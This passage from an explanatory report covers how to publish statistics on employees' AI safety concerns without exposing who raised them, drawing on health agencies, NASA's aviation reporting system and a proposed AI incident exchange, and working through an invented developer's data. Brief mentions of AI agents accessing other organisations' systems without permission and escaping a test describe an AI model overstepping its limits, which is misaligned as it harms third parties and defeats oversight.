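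The rule also covers exclusions, so a study may not report that it left out seven patients who hadn't taken a particular drug. A developer could make the same mistake when explaining how it narrowed down a set of employee concerns. CMS relies largely on researchers to apply the rule themselves. Under the policy on its website in 2009, researchers could publish without a review and could ask for one if unsure.

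The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes NCHS figures in WONDER, an online database. CDC's *FAQs* explain that the software removes a total when only one row is missing, and removes the column of percentages when any row is missing. It also sorts hidden values as if they were below zero. Otherwise, a reader could rank counties by death rate, see a hidden county between two published rates, and multiply those rates by the county's population to estimate its number of deaths. A developer that put survey results on a sortable dashboard would need to keep hidden values out of the ranking in the same way.

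WONDER's users also have to accept CDC's *Data Use Restrictions*, which forbid any attempt to identify a person or an establishment. They also forbid research on re-identification methods, which may deter casual snooping but stops honest researchers from testing the protections the way Imperial College London's specialists did for Anthropic.

The Department of Education's ranges can hide individual results even when everyone in a group has the same result, which a minimum group size can't do. For groups of 6 to 15 pupils, the Department publishes only whether the share who passed was below 50%. For 16 to 30 pupils, it uses ranges about 20 percentage points wide, and the ranges narrow as groups get larger. If all 12 members of a team report pressure to skip a test, a developer using this method would publish "50% or more", which would also be true if only 7 had reported it. A board would learn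 that the team had a problem, but colleagues couldn't be sure how any one member had answered.

HESA's rounding can hide one person's answer when they join a group. In the earlier example, the evaluations team's survey went from 11 answers with four reports of pressure to 12 answers with five. Rounded to the nearest five, both months would show ten answers and five reports, so readers couldn't tell what the new engineer had said. But this works only when the old and new report counts happen to round to the same number. If reports had risen from two to three, the published number would have jumped from zero to five, and anyone who knew that nothing else had changed would know the new engineer's answer.

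### How agencies choose a number

CMS and NCHS belong to the same government department and protect similar information, but NCHS would publish a count of ten deaths while CMS would withhold a count of ten patients. CMS also publishes zeros, which NCHS withholds. The reasons the two agencies give for their minimums would justify a minimum of five or 20 equally well.

According to CDC's *Fatal Injury Data*, the NCHS rule for state and county deaths came from an agreement with the association that represents state vital records offices. The rule was stricter than the previous one and applied to deaths from 2008 onwards. WONDER still shows small counts for 1980, so readers can see a count of three heart disease deaths in a county for that year but not for 2010. The CMS minimum was the same in 2009 as in 2024, even though tools for identifying people in published data improved greatly in between.

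State agencies set their own rules. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) hide counts from one to nine but allow zeros to be shown. The *Data Release Reference Document* (2026) from CSTE, the US association of state epidemiologists, is a guide for health agencies writing or updating such policies.

Some agencies consider the size of the population as well as the count, because 12 complainants are much easier to identify in a team of 13 than in one of 400. California DHCS, the state's health care department, sets minimums for both the population and the number of cases, and scores publications for risk. WONDER hides county figures in some datasets only if the county's population is small.

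Other minimums are partly meant to prevent the publication of unreliable figures. State Cancer Profiles, a US government website, hides survey results based on fewer than 50 people, both to protect confidentiality and to avoid unstable estimates. A developer that applied a minimum of 50 to a complete count of employee concerns would withhold a lot of data under a rule designed partly for samples.

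### Places and people missing from the data

Researchers can use the unsuppressed data from 1980 to measure how much information suppression removes. *Estimating County-Level Mortality Rates Using Highly Censored Data From CDC WONDER* (Quick, 2019) split that year's heart disease deaths by county and by six age groups. Nearly half of the more than 18,000 counts were below ten, even though heart disease was the country's leading cause of death.

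Researchers sometimes fill these gaps by assuming that a county's hidden rate matches its state's average. When Quick tried this on the 1980 data, the estimated death rates were too high in many rural counties of the upper Midwest. A more complex model, which uses data from neighbouring counties and other age groups, gave more precise estimates.

Such models can recover a lot of detail. In North Carolina, a minimum of 16 deaths hid heart disease death rates for 30% of census tracts, but only 5% remained hidden after smoothing, according to *Bayesian Models to Generate Small Area Estimates of Population Health*. The models would be less helpful for a developer with one badly run team, because they assume that neighbours are alike. They would move that team's estimate towards the company average and make the problem look smaller than it was.

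National totals can hide how much is missing locally. *Exploring the Association Between the “Big Five” Personality Traits and Fatal Opioid Overdose* used WONDER's figures on opioid deaths in 3,007 counties. In 2014, only 585 of those counties had visible counts, but they accounted for 84% of the deaths. The other 4,700 or so deaths were spread across about 2,400 counties whose counts were withheld, so readers couldn't tell a county with nine deaths from one with none.

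Suppression makes it much harder to estimate death rates for rural areas and minority populations, as Quick notes, even though both carry a heavy burden of chronic disease. Researchers who study these groups may have to guess the hidden counts. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* treated each hidden count as five deaths in its totals. For the groups with the most hidden data, it also tested how the trends would look if every hidden count were one, five or nine.

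Rare events cause the same problem. *Hypertensive disorders of pregnancy (HDP) mortality in the United States*, a study of mothers' deaths linked to high blood pressure, could not compare years for several ethnic groups, three of the four US regions, or rural areas, so it combined their deaths from 1999 to 2023 into totals. An AI developer could also combine rare failures over time, but not over 25 years, because a model may be in use for only a year or two.

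### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has published confidential reports for 50 years without requiring a minimum number of reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

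The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has worked in much the same way ever since:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew writes an account of what happened and sends it to NASA, with their contact details on a separate strip.
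2. NASA's analysts read the account and may call the reporter with questions. They forward reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached, so confidentiality doesn't cover those.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no record of the name.
4. The analysts delete the names of people and airlines, and generalise or remove dates, times and other details that could identify someone.
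5. NASA adds accounts to a public database and reprints some in a bulletin called CALLBACK.

The proof of filing can spare the reporter a penalty. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives any fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of the necessary qualifications.

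In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, recalls filing a report with NASA after clipping the corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The incident had no consequences, but other pilots could learn from the account. Accascina filed the report because NASA protected reporters' identities and had no power to punish them.

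A published account like this has a cohort of one. It protects the pilot because, with the identifying details removed, hundreds of thousands of other pilots could have written it. Even with the most careful editing, an account of an AI agent escaping a particular kind of test may fit only two or three companies and perhaps a dozen of their employees. Language models that can search the web further increase the risk that the remaining details will identify the source.

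NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and people who file may differ from those who don't. The waiver adds another bias because pilots have the most to gain from reporting mistakes that the FAA could punish. A hundred reports of airspace violations and ten of faulty equipment wouldn't show that violations were ten times as common.

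### Protecting airlines and hospitals

US airlines also pool data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. They contribute flight data and safety reports from their employees. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data so that the FAA doesn't have to. The programme's rules restrict the data to safety work and forbid its use for punishment. A board of government and industry representatives approves the studies, and the results don't name airlines. Each airline can compare its own data with the pooled data but can't see a competitor's.

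This works partly because more than 40 airlines take part. An airline that subtracts its own figures from the total learns only the others' combined figures. A developer that did the same in a pool of five would get the combined figures of just four competitors, and would probably know which of them was largest. Dominance rules address this weakness.

Hospitals also worry about their reputations and about lawsuits. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can report errors to outside bodies called patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't use those reports as evidence. The information can be published as "nonidentifiable" only if it doesn't identify the patient, the provider or the person who reported the error.

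Federal rules offer two ways to de-identify providers and reporters. A statistical expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Alternatively, the publisher can remove a fixed list of details, including names, exact dates and most locations smaller than a state. The list also covers the provider's staff, parent company and affiliates. With this method, the publisher must also have no actual knowledge that anyone could identify the provider or the reporter from what is left.

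Under the second method, a report of the missed penicillin allergy in the earlier example would omit the hospital, the town, the month and any detail known to point to the pharmacist. Readers would still learn that an AI scribe had left an allergy out of a discharge letter, which is what other hospitals need to know. The hospital would be hard to identify among the about 6,000 in the United States. But if the report also named the scribe, and only one hospital group in the state used it, removing the hospital's name would do little to hide its identity.

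Legal protection doesn't guarantee useful statistics. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared. For AI, it recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with reports going to an independent outside body.

### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 a coalition of technology companies proposed a confidential reporting system for AI, citing NASA's as a model. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft, written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. The draft calls for neutral governance so that no single vendor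 controls the findings.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which members would have to report any case in which an AI system accessed another organisation's systems without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it shouldn't. The first report would be confidential and due within four business days. Within 30 days, the member would publish a preliminary account "when appropriate", and within 90 days it would describe what it had fixed.

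A public account from the organisation involved is useful, but it makes SAFE quite different from NASA's system, which never names the airline. It would also make SAFE's statistics easier to trace to individual members. If SAFE reported three incidents in a quarter and two members had each published an account of one, readers would know that the third happened either at a member that hadn't published one or at one of those two.

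SAFE also offers no formal protection to companies that disclose damaging information. Its draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", whereas a pilot's intent helps determine whether the FAA waives a penalty. The coalition expects members to take part anyway because cybersecurity firms are used to sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". His remark is weak evidence of how OpenAI and Anthropic would respond. Neither had joined the coalition when Cybersecurity Dive covered the proposal, even though their models' attacks on other companies had helped prompt the proposal.

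Another Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, compared the software that runs an AI agent to a flight recorder. Members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, actions and credentials after an incident. In aviation, however, recorder data mainly serves accident investigators and programmes such as ASIAS, while NASA's system depends on what people choose to write. An agent's logs could contain a customer's documents, so an exchange that collected them would need much stronger security than one that collected short narratives.

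Accascina supports the comparison with aviation but points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Companies would run SAFE, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and their lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. A company could point out concrete risks in publishing a lesson but could not decide alone whether to publish it.

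A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised a more basic objection in the comments. Controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if its pilot says nothing, but the public learned of the recent AI incidents only when the companies disclosed them. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. Flores's objection is strong because a pilot who expects the FAA to find out anyway has good reason to file, while a developer may reasonably expect that nobody will notice.

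Independent researchers who report a flaw can face legal trouble, and their report may reach only one of the affected developers. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a central organisation that would pass reports to everyone concerned, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

### Who should hold the raw reports

An outside holder can prevent an employee's managers from reading the original complaint if the employee reports to it directly, whereas a minimum cohort size cannot. Pilots can write to NASA without asking their airline, but SAFE is built around reports from member organisations, so an engineer could not use it in the same way to bypass a manager who wanted to hide an incident.

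The outside holder also has to be independent of whoever imposes penalties. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine industries, call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting run by a body that isn't a regulator. They found that a single system rarely works for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people don't volunteer information that could get them fined. Regulators may also prefer not to receive reports that would reflect badly on them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for learning and punishment.

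California has only partly separated incident reporting from enforcement. Developers report incidents to Cal OES and the attorney general seeks penalties, but SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to other state agencies. The federal government could still choose a different arrangement. In October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force asked an official, Emil Michael, to establish incident reporting mechanisms (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

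A single outside holder would also have statistical advantages. If an engineer complained to both a developer and a charity, neither could normally tell that its figures overlapped with the other's. A single holder that received both reports could count the engineer once and plan its tables so that readers couldn't single anyone out by comparing them. It could also combine several developers' employees into one group large enough to publish.

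An outside body that held the reports would still need rules for what it published. A count of one concern from a named developer's evaluations team in May would expose the engineer who raised it just as badly if NASA published it. For statistics on millions of users, where few readers know anyone in the data, a sensible threshold probably provides most of the protection. For employee concerns, having an outside body hold the reports probably matters more, because a manager who can read a complaint doesn't need the published statistics to identify who made it.

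The history of aviation supports this view but doesn't prove it. NASA says ASRS has never revealed a reporter's identity in more than two million reports. But pilots also get the waiver of penalties, so trust in NASA can't be the only reason they report. The closest thing to a test was the FAA's handover to NASA in 1976. The FAA had already offered to waive some penalties under its own scheme, and still concluded that it needed an outsider.

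NASA protects reporters partly by giving their names back, so it has no names for a hacker to steal or a court to demand. Like a fully anonymous channel, an organization that copied this method exactly couldn't apply a minimum number of people to its statistics, because it would have no names to count. If it replaced the names with codes, it would have to protect the method of making the codes as carefully as the names themselves.

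## One year of employee concerns at an invented developer, worked through

No AI developer has published a breakdown of its employees' safety concerns, so the data below are invented. The imaginary developer receives 96 concerns in a year and sorts each one into a single type. The last column counts the distinct people who filed them.

| Department | Testing | Security | Release process | Model behaviour | Total | People |
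| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 14 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 34 | 20 |
| Engineering | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Product | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 17 | 12 |
| Security | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Policy | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Operations | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 26 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 96 | 61 |

One member of the Security department filed six of the department's seven security concerns. Nobody else filed more than one concern of the same type, though many people filed concerns of several types.

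A board would learn from this table that Research filed more than half of the testing concerns and that nearly half of Product's concerns were about the release process. But the table also shows a single testing concern from Security. Only four people there filed anything, so colleagues could probably guess who wrote it.

### A minimum number of concerns

The simplest rule is to withhold any cell with too few concerns. Suppose the developer still prints the totals.

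| Minimum | Cells published, out of 24 | Concerns in those cells | Withheld cells that readers can work out exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 13 | 84 | Product's 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 66 | Research's 3 and Engineering's 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 25 | None |

With a minimum of five, the developer publishes only a third of the cells, but they contain 69% of the concerns. Ritchie measures usefulness by the share of cells published, which makes the loss look larger than counting concerns does. A board looking for the largest problems would lose little, but a reader interested in Policy or Operations would see only the row totals.

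Those totals also let readers work out some of the hidden counts. Research's visible cells add up to 31 out of 34, so the hidden one must be 3, and the same subtraction gives Engineering's 4. Complementary suppression would mean hiding at least one more cell in each row. Hiding Research's 6 and Engineering's 5 would remove the fewest concerns from the table, leaving 55 in six cells.

Whether the original leak matters depends on what the developer is trying to hide. One of Ritchie's two measures of risk tallies only exposed counts of 1 or 2. By that measure, a minimum of three exposes Product's count of 2, while a minimum of five exposes nothing. The other measure tallies any exposed count below the threshold, and there a minimum of five does worse than a minimum of three. A minimum of ten exposes nothing by either measure, because no row has exactly one hidden cell, but it withholds almost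 three-quarters of the concerns.

### A minimum number of people

Security's cell of 7 concerns meets a minimum of five concerns, even though they come from two people. If the developer instead requires at least five people, it has to withhold that cell, which leaves seven cells and 59 concerns. It also has to withhold the row totals for Security and Operations, which come from four and three people respectively.

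The 7 was the most misleading figure in the table. One person filed six of the Security department's seven concerns, yet readers could take the total to mean that worry about security was widespread there. That person may have been right all six times, but the total doesn't measure how many colleagues agreed.

Much larger reporting systems have the same problem. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), two people filed about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 whistleblower tips that the US Securities and Exchange Commission received that year. The same two had filed more than 14,000 the year before. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, puts everyone else's tips at about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024. The total alone was therefore misleading in both 2024 and 2025. It rose by about 7,000 in 2024, when tips from everyone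 else were flat, and by only about 2,000 in 2025, when tips from everyone else rose by about 4,000.

Publishers also have to decide what counts as one report. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority received 333 reports containing 886 allegations between April and June 2026 (*Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q2*, 2026). NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up data collection* adds a second case when a worker who suffers for raising a concern reports that too. A developer that followed the same rule would count each worker who reported retaliation at least twice in its total.

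### Two lists instead of one table

The developer can avoid small cells by publishing one list by type and another by department. Security, Policy and Operations each have too few people to be listed separately at a minimum of ten. Policy and Operations together have nine, so the developer has to merge all three.

| List | Group | Concerns | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By type | Testing | 26 | 26 |
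| By type | Security | 23 | 18 |
| By type | Release process | 24 | 24 |
| By type | Model behaviour | 23 | 23 |
| By department | Research | 34 | 20 |
| By department | Engineering | 24 | 16 |
| By department | Product | 17 | 12 |
| By department | Security, Policy and Operations | 21 | 13 |

Both lists include all 96 concerns, and every figure comes from at least 12 people, but readers can't tell which department raised which type of concern. From these lists alone, Research could have filed between 0 and 20 of the 26 testing concerns, since each came from a different person and only 20 people in Research filed anything.

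The Arkansas Department of Health similarly recommends breaking data down by only one characteristic at a time when numbers are tiny. The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) uses this format for concerns that English health workers took to "guardians", the staff who handle them. Nurses and midwives brought 10,446 of the 37,770 cases in 2025/26, and 6,618 of all cases involved patient safety or the quality of care. Readers can't tell how many cases fell into both groups. With numbers this large, the office could have published that figure without much risk, so its choice of format is not evidence that privacy required it.

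The health service also lets one case count under several themes, so its percentages add up to more than 100. If each of Research's 34 concerns could likewise count under several types, readers could no longer find a hidden cell by subtracting the other cells from 34.

Printing the number of concerns beside the number of people can also expose someone who reported repeatedly. The two numbers match for every type except security, where 23 concerns came from 18 people. Colleagues who know of someone in the Security department who kept complaining would take the difference as confirmation that this person filed reports. Publishing only the number of people would avoid this and keep one person's six reports from inflating the figure.

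The developer can safely add either of two figures to the lists, but not both. If it reports that 14 people in Research raised testing concerns, readers can subtract and learn that 12 people elsewhere did, which still meets a minimum of ten. Research's 20 remaining concerns came from at least 11 people. But if the developer also reports Research's 11 concerns about model behaviour, only nine of the department's concerns remain, so they must come from fewer than ten people. The developer should choose which figure to publish before anyone asks for the other.

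### Adding noise to the department totals

The developer could publish counts for all six departments separately if it added random noise to them. At an epsilon of 1, the amount of noise depends on how many times one person can be counted. If the developer counts concerns and allows up to six per person, the noise changes a count by no more than about 18 in 95% of cases. If it counts each person once, that limit falls to about 3.

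| Department | Concerns | Likely published range | People | Likely published range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 34 | 16 to 52 | 20 | 17 to 23 |
| Engineering | 24 | 6 to 42 | 16 | 13 to 19 |
| Product | 17 | −1 to 35 | 12 | 9 to 15 |
| Security | 11 | −7 to 29 | 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Policy | 7 | −11 to 25 | 6 | 3 to 9 |
| Operations | 3 | −15 to 21 | 3 | 0 to 6 |

The noisy counts of concerns are nearly useless, because the developer has to add enough noise to every department to hide one prolific reporter. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) describes this as a general problem when a few people contribute far more data than the rest. The noisy counts of people are much more useful. Readers could see that Research had many more reporters than Policy, though Operations would appear to have more than Security over a quarter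 of the time.

The cap of six is itself flawed because the developer chose it by looking at the data. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024) points out that choosing a cap this way cancels the formal guarantee. Publishing a cap of six would suggest that somebody had filed six concerns. The developer should set the cap before the year begins, even if that means discarding some reports.

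To apply a cap, the developer must also keep identifiers it could otherwise delete, as Amin and colleagues note. They warn that people who change their identifiers often, perhaps because they value privacy most, can get the least protection. An employee who opened a new anonymous account for each of six reports would count as six people.

Noise works less well for the list by type, because one person can appear under all four types. Allowing this raises the noise to about 12 in either direction. *Plume* (2022), a paper on running differential privacy on large datasets, describes the alternative of counting each person in only a limited number of categories, chosen at random. With a limit of one, the noise falls back to about 3. But the 61 people appear 91 times in the list by type, so the developer would discard 30 of those appearances, or about a third. The full table has the same problem.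 Only Research's 14 testing concerns would be larger than noise of 12.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) generally prefers making small random changes to counts over applying a fixed rule it calls 10-5, according to its *Overview of statistical disclosure control*. The random changes allow small counts to be published because readers don't know which ones are real. But the ONS says the fixed rule may be better for particularly sensitive data, which probably includes employees' complaints about their managers.

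### Small counts and trends

Even if the developer ignored privacy and published the full table every year, it would be hard to tell from Engineering's 4 concerns about the release process whether things were getting better or worse.

The 4 is a complete count, so it has no sampling error. But with the same staff and the same problems, chance could easily have produced 2 or 7. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality* (Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues) treats a count of deaths as one of many results that the same circumstances could have produced, and uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for infrequent events that happen independently. For a count of D, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with shape D to the 97.5th percentile of one with shape D + 1. For a count of 4, the interval is 1.1 to 10.2.

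They also give a simple test for small counts, which treats a change as real only if the two intervals don't overlap.

| Count this year | 95% interval | Count next year needed to show a rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (Engineering, release process) | 1 to 10 | 18 |
| 14 (Research, testing) | 8 to 23 | 34 |
| 26 (all testing concerns) | 17 to 38 | 52 |
| 96 (all concerns) | 78 to 117 | 140 |

Even a fall from 4 to zero would not pass the statistical test. Kochanek and colleagues acknowledge that the test is conservative. A more exact one would accept a rise from 4 to 13, but that is still more than triple. The number of real concerns probably varies even more than the Poisson model assumes, because one cancelled test can prompt five colleagues to complain in the same week.

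The Arkansas Department of Health recommends marking rates based on 16 or fewer events as unreliable. The largest count in the invented table is 14, so all 24 cells would need a warning. Every count of concerns in the two lists is at least 17. Publishing the lists instead of the table therefore loses less information about trends than it seems to, because the omitted cells were too small to show most changes.

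This uncertainty matters less to a board that wants to know what happened this year. Four engineers complained about the release process, and somebody should find out why. The board can ask for the details in private, where the company controls who sees them.

### Quarterly figures, delays and single cases

Quarterly figures would reveal a sudden problem sooner, but the developer receives only about 24 concerns a quarter, or about six of each type. With a minimum of ten people, it could usually publish only the quarterly total. The National Guardian's Office can publish its themes every quarter because it receives more than 8,500 cases each time.

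Publishing quarterly and yearly totals together also lets readers work out a withheld quarter by subtraction. If the developer published a yearly total of 96 concerns and quarterly totals of 30, 28 and 31, readers could calculate that the withheld quarter had 7. Subtraction is less reliable for counts of people, because someone who files in two quarters is counted in both quarters but only once in the year.

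Delaying publication makes it harder to connect a figure with a recent argument or resignation. The FCA posted its figures for April to June 2026 in late August. A developer might wait longer, until it had closed every investigation from that year, but by then it might have replaced the models that people complained about.

The developer can't use the arithmetic to decide whether to describe single cases. The SEC summarises some cases in a few sentences. In one, several whistleblowers exposed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project and shared more than $4.5 million. The summary doesn't name the employer, which could be any of a very large number of companies. Readers of an AI developer's own report, however, know who the employer is. The developer could describe broad themes instead, as NHS England's *Annual report on worker whistleblowing disclosures 2024/25* does.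 One of its themes is poor culture within primary care organisations.

Themes would still leave out the person in Security who filed six concerns. Counting people instead of concerns reduces the six to one, and merging departments hides that they came from Security. If the concerns were correct, they could be the most important thing that happened at the company that year, and none of the protected statistics would show them. A short account of the case could, but the developer should publish one only if the person who filed the concerns agrees.
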